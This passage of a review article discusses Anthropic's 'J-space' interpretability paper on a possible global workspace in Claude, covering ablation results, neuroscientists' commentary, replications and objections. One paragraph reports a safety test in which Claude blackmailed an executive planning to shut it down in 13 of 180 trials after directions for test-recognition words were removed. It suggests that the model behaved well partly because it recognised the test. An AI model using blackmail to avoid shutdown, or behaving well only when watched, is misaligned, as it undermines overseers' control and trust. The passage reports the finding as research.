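"Spanish" was present in the J-space during all the tasks, but only some of the answers depended on it. The model also had to use the number of characters in a line to decide where to break it, as in the earlier line-length study, but no number appeared in the J-space while it did so. When the researchers asked for the number, it appeared there, and changing it changed the answer.

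In a broader test, they removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at every position, except those for words the model was likely to say next. The model remained about as good at judging sentiment, answering multiple-choice questions and finding answers in a passage. Its accuracy on questions with an unspoken intermediate step fell almost to zero, and its summaries, translations and sonnets scored below those of an intact Haiku 4.5. Its accuracy on maths problems fell less when it wrote out its working, perhaps because it could then keep intermediate results in the text.

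The pattern broadly fits the theory, but ablation also harmed performance on trivia questions, which do not obviously need flexible reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues say they cannot predict which tasks will need the J-space. Without such predictions, researchers can easily label a task "automatic" in hindsight, because ablation did not harm performance on it.

Ablating the J-space also made Claude's descriptions of its own experience more detached and mechanical. Claude's descriptions of another person's feelings changed in the same way, so the result shows that the J-space supports a certain kind of language, not that the model has experiences.

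### Dehaene and Naccache's commentary

Dehaene and Naccache discussed the work with Jack Lindsey, who supervised it, while the paper was still in draft. They call the finding a landmark and accept several parallels between the model's workspace and the human one. In both, the contents are reportable and limited, many parts of the system can use them, and deliberate reasoning depends on them more than routine processing does. They also accept the evidence for broadcasting. Feed-forward layers in the middle of the model amplified J-lens directions up to about ten times as much as random directions.

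They also list important differences. The J-space can hold about 25 active words, whereas most estimates of human working memory are three or four items, though several words may express one idea. When the model read a list of unrelated words, the J-space held only about six of them at once, and only one or two in any single layer. When all 80 words on the list belonged to one category, nearly all of them appeared in the J-space after the model had read only the first few, so it was evidently representing the category rather than remembering the list.

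A second difference is that the brain theory predicts dedicated workspace neurons, while J-lens directions are spread in superposition across the units that carry everything else. The brain's workspace also relies on recurrence, in which activity loops between areas and sustains itself. In a transformer, information passes through the layers only once for each token. Dehaene and Naccache suggest that successive layers may partly substitute for successive moments in the brain, and that each token the model writes becomes input for the next pass. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) objects that a result from a single pass doesn't establish the recurrence that several theories of consciousness require.

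The neuroscientists' main doubt in their first draft was about ignition, and they proposed presenting a stimulus at different strengths to test for it. Gurnee and colleagues later mixed the input vectors of two country names in varying proportions. In the early layers, the activations changed gradually with the mixture. From about 38% of the way through the network, they switched abruptly from one country to the other. Even with the most ambiguous mixtures, the activations usually clearly favoured one country.

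This all-or-none switch resembles ignition, and the researchers also found it with a measurement that did not use the J-lens. But activity outside the J-space also became all-or-none, slightly later and less sharply. Gurnee and colleagues cite Janiak and colleagues, who had earlier found similar sharp boundaries in the middle layers of language models. The switch may therefore be a general property of deep networks rather than a sign that information has entered a workspace. *The Ignition Index* (2026) proposes comparing transformers with Mamba models, which lack attention, to test whether ignition depends on the kind of broadcasting that attention allows.

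Other experiments also followed the commentary's suggestions or addressed the same questions:

| Test used with people | Version for a language model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do two tasks at once | Keep a concept in mind while solving an arithmetic problem | The answer reached the J-space in 72% of trials, down from 95% |
| Avoid an answer that comes to mind | Read about croissants and the Louvre, then name a country other than France | Removing "France" from the early workspace layers made failures about five times as common |
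| Link two events across a gap | Learn that "violin" at the start of a list means "river" at the end | In preliminary results, ablation did harm only when other words came between them |
| Notice one's own errors | Try not to think about something while copying a sentence | "Damn" appeared in the J-space in 82% of trials |

The avoidance test is the most informative. Removing "France" from those early layers hardly affected the model's ability to name France when asked, so the damage was specific to avoiding the word. The "damn" result is harder to interpret. It appeared in only 30% of trials before the model was trained as an assistant, but Gurnee and colleagues did not show that failing to suppress a thought caused it. The instruction alone might have caused it.

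Dehaene and Naccache also proposed the local-global test but give no result for it. A person hears AAAAB repeatedly and comes to expect the B, even though it breaks the run of A's. Predicting the next A from the ones just before it does not require consciousness, but learning the pattern of the whole sequence does. Ablating the J-space should therefore impair only predictions based on the whole sequence.

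### Replications and objections

Neel Nanda wrote *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* at Anthropic's request. He and two colleagues repeated some of the paper's experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, calculating the Jacobian from only 25 prompts. Swaps weakly affected what the model reported, and instructions to hold something in mind worked moderately well. The multilingual experiments replicated, but those on poetry and arithmetic did not, possibly because Qwen is a weaker model or because of mistakes in the replication.

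The questions with an unspoken step also gave a different result in Qwen, where swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. Nanda suggests that the questions were too easy and used closely related pairs such as France and Paris. A model could reach "Paris" by combining a general direction for French things with one for capital cities, without first identifying France. The timing result from Claude counts against this explanation for Claude, but not for Qwen.

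Nanda is convinced that models have a kind of working memory for intermediate results and that the J-lens gives imperfect access to it, but takes no strong position on whether this memory resembles a global workspace. The review is also cautious about using the lens to detect hidden reasoning. In one safety test, Claude had the chance to blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. It never did so in 180 trials, but did in 13 of 180 after researchers removed directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional". The researchers concluded that recognising the test had contributed to Claude's good behaviour. Nanda points out that removing the directions may simply have stopped the model from writing that the situation was a test, which would affect whatever it wrote next.

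*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) extended the work to models that pass information through the same layers repeatedly, which makes them more like the brain's recurrent circuits. It found a workspace in these models too, although recurrence changed how the workspace connected to the rest of the model. In one model, the J-lens stopped working after about two repetitions.

Other results suggest that the J-lens is less special than the name "J-space" implies. Gurnee and colleagues say that the logit lens captures much of the same structure, though less reliably. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) used both lenses to look for words that a small model, Minerva-7B, represented but suppressed. In the workspace layers, the J-lens found them for 25 prompts and the logit lens for 21. According to *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026), most of the J-lens's signal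 comes from a small share of position pairs, and much of it is at short distances. The average over all later positions may therefore reveal less than the formula suggests about what a model could say much later.

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel, quoted in *Anthropic's global workvibes theory*, raises a more basic objection. He argues that Gurnee and colleagues kept only the parts of the theory that naturally accompany reportability and dropped most of its other requirements. If researchers search for directions that make a model say certain words, it is unsurprising that those directions control its reports. Averaging over many contexts also favours directions that have similar effects in many situations, so the method itself partly produces the appearance of broadcasting.

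The objection is strong for the experiments on reports, where Gurnee and colleagues concede that some link was expected. It does not explain why changing "spider" to "ant" changes the number of legs, or why removing "France" makes the model worse at *not* saying "France". Gurnee and colleagues also repeated the test of intermediate steps with directions found without the lens. Swapping the J-space part gave the intended answer in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the much larger remainder. The 28% fell to 6% when they prevented the remainder from affecting the J-space in later layers.

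These results are good evidence that the J-space holds information that models use in reasoning. They do not show that the J-space is a workspace as Baars's theory describes it, because that workspace connects separate specialised processors. Gurnee and colleagues found no clearly separate processors in the model, and they do not know what determines which information enters the J-space.

### What each field gained

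The researchers used the theory mainly to decide what to look for. They started with reportable representations and then checked for flexible use, limited capacity and ignition. The J-lens itself came from interpretability and combines the logit lens with earlier work on averaging Jacobians.

The theory may not have been necessary, however, since Nanda argues for a shared working memory without using neuroscience. A model that performs several steps in one pass has to store the intermediate results, and a consistent format lets many later parts of the model use them. If this argument is right, brains and language models may have similar workspaces because they have to solve a similar problem, even if they solve it in different ways. Some of the resemblance could also come from the training text, in which people describe trying not to think about things and failing.

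Neuroscientists can use the model to test which parts of the theory depend on one another. Recurrence and dedicated neurons are central to the brain version, but Claude has several of the workspace's functions without either. Researchers can also replace one concept with another inside the model and see which abilities change, an experiment that Dehaene and Naccache say neuroscientists can still only dream of doing.

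The J-space also suggests an experiment on brains. Dehaene and Naccache still expect dedicated workspace neurons, but they note that recent recordings from the prefrontal cortex hint at overlapping codes like those in language models. Researchers could record many prefrontal neurons while an animal reports whether it saw a faint image. If the theory's original prediction is right, a distinct group of neurons should carry information about the images the animal reports. If the brain uses something like the J-space, the same neurons should also carry information the animal cannot report, but in different patterns of activity.
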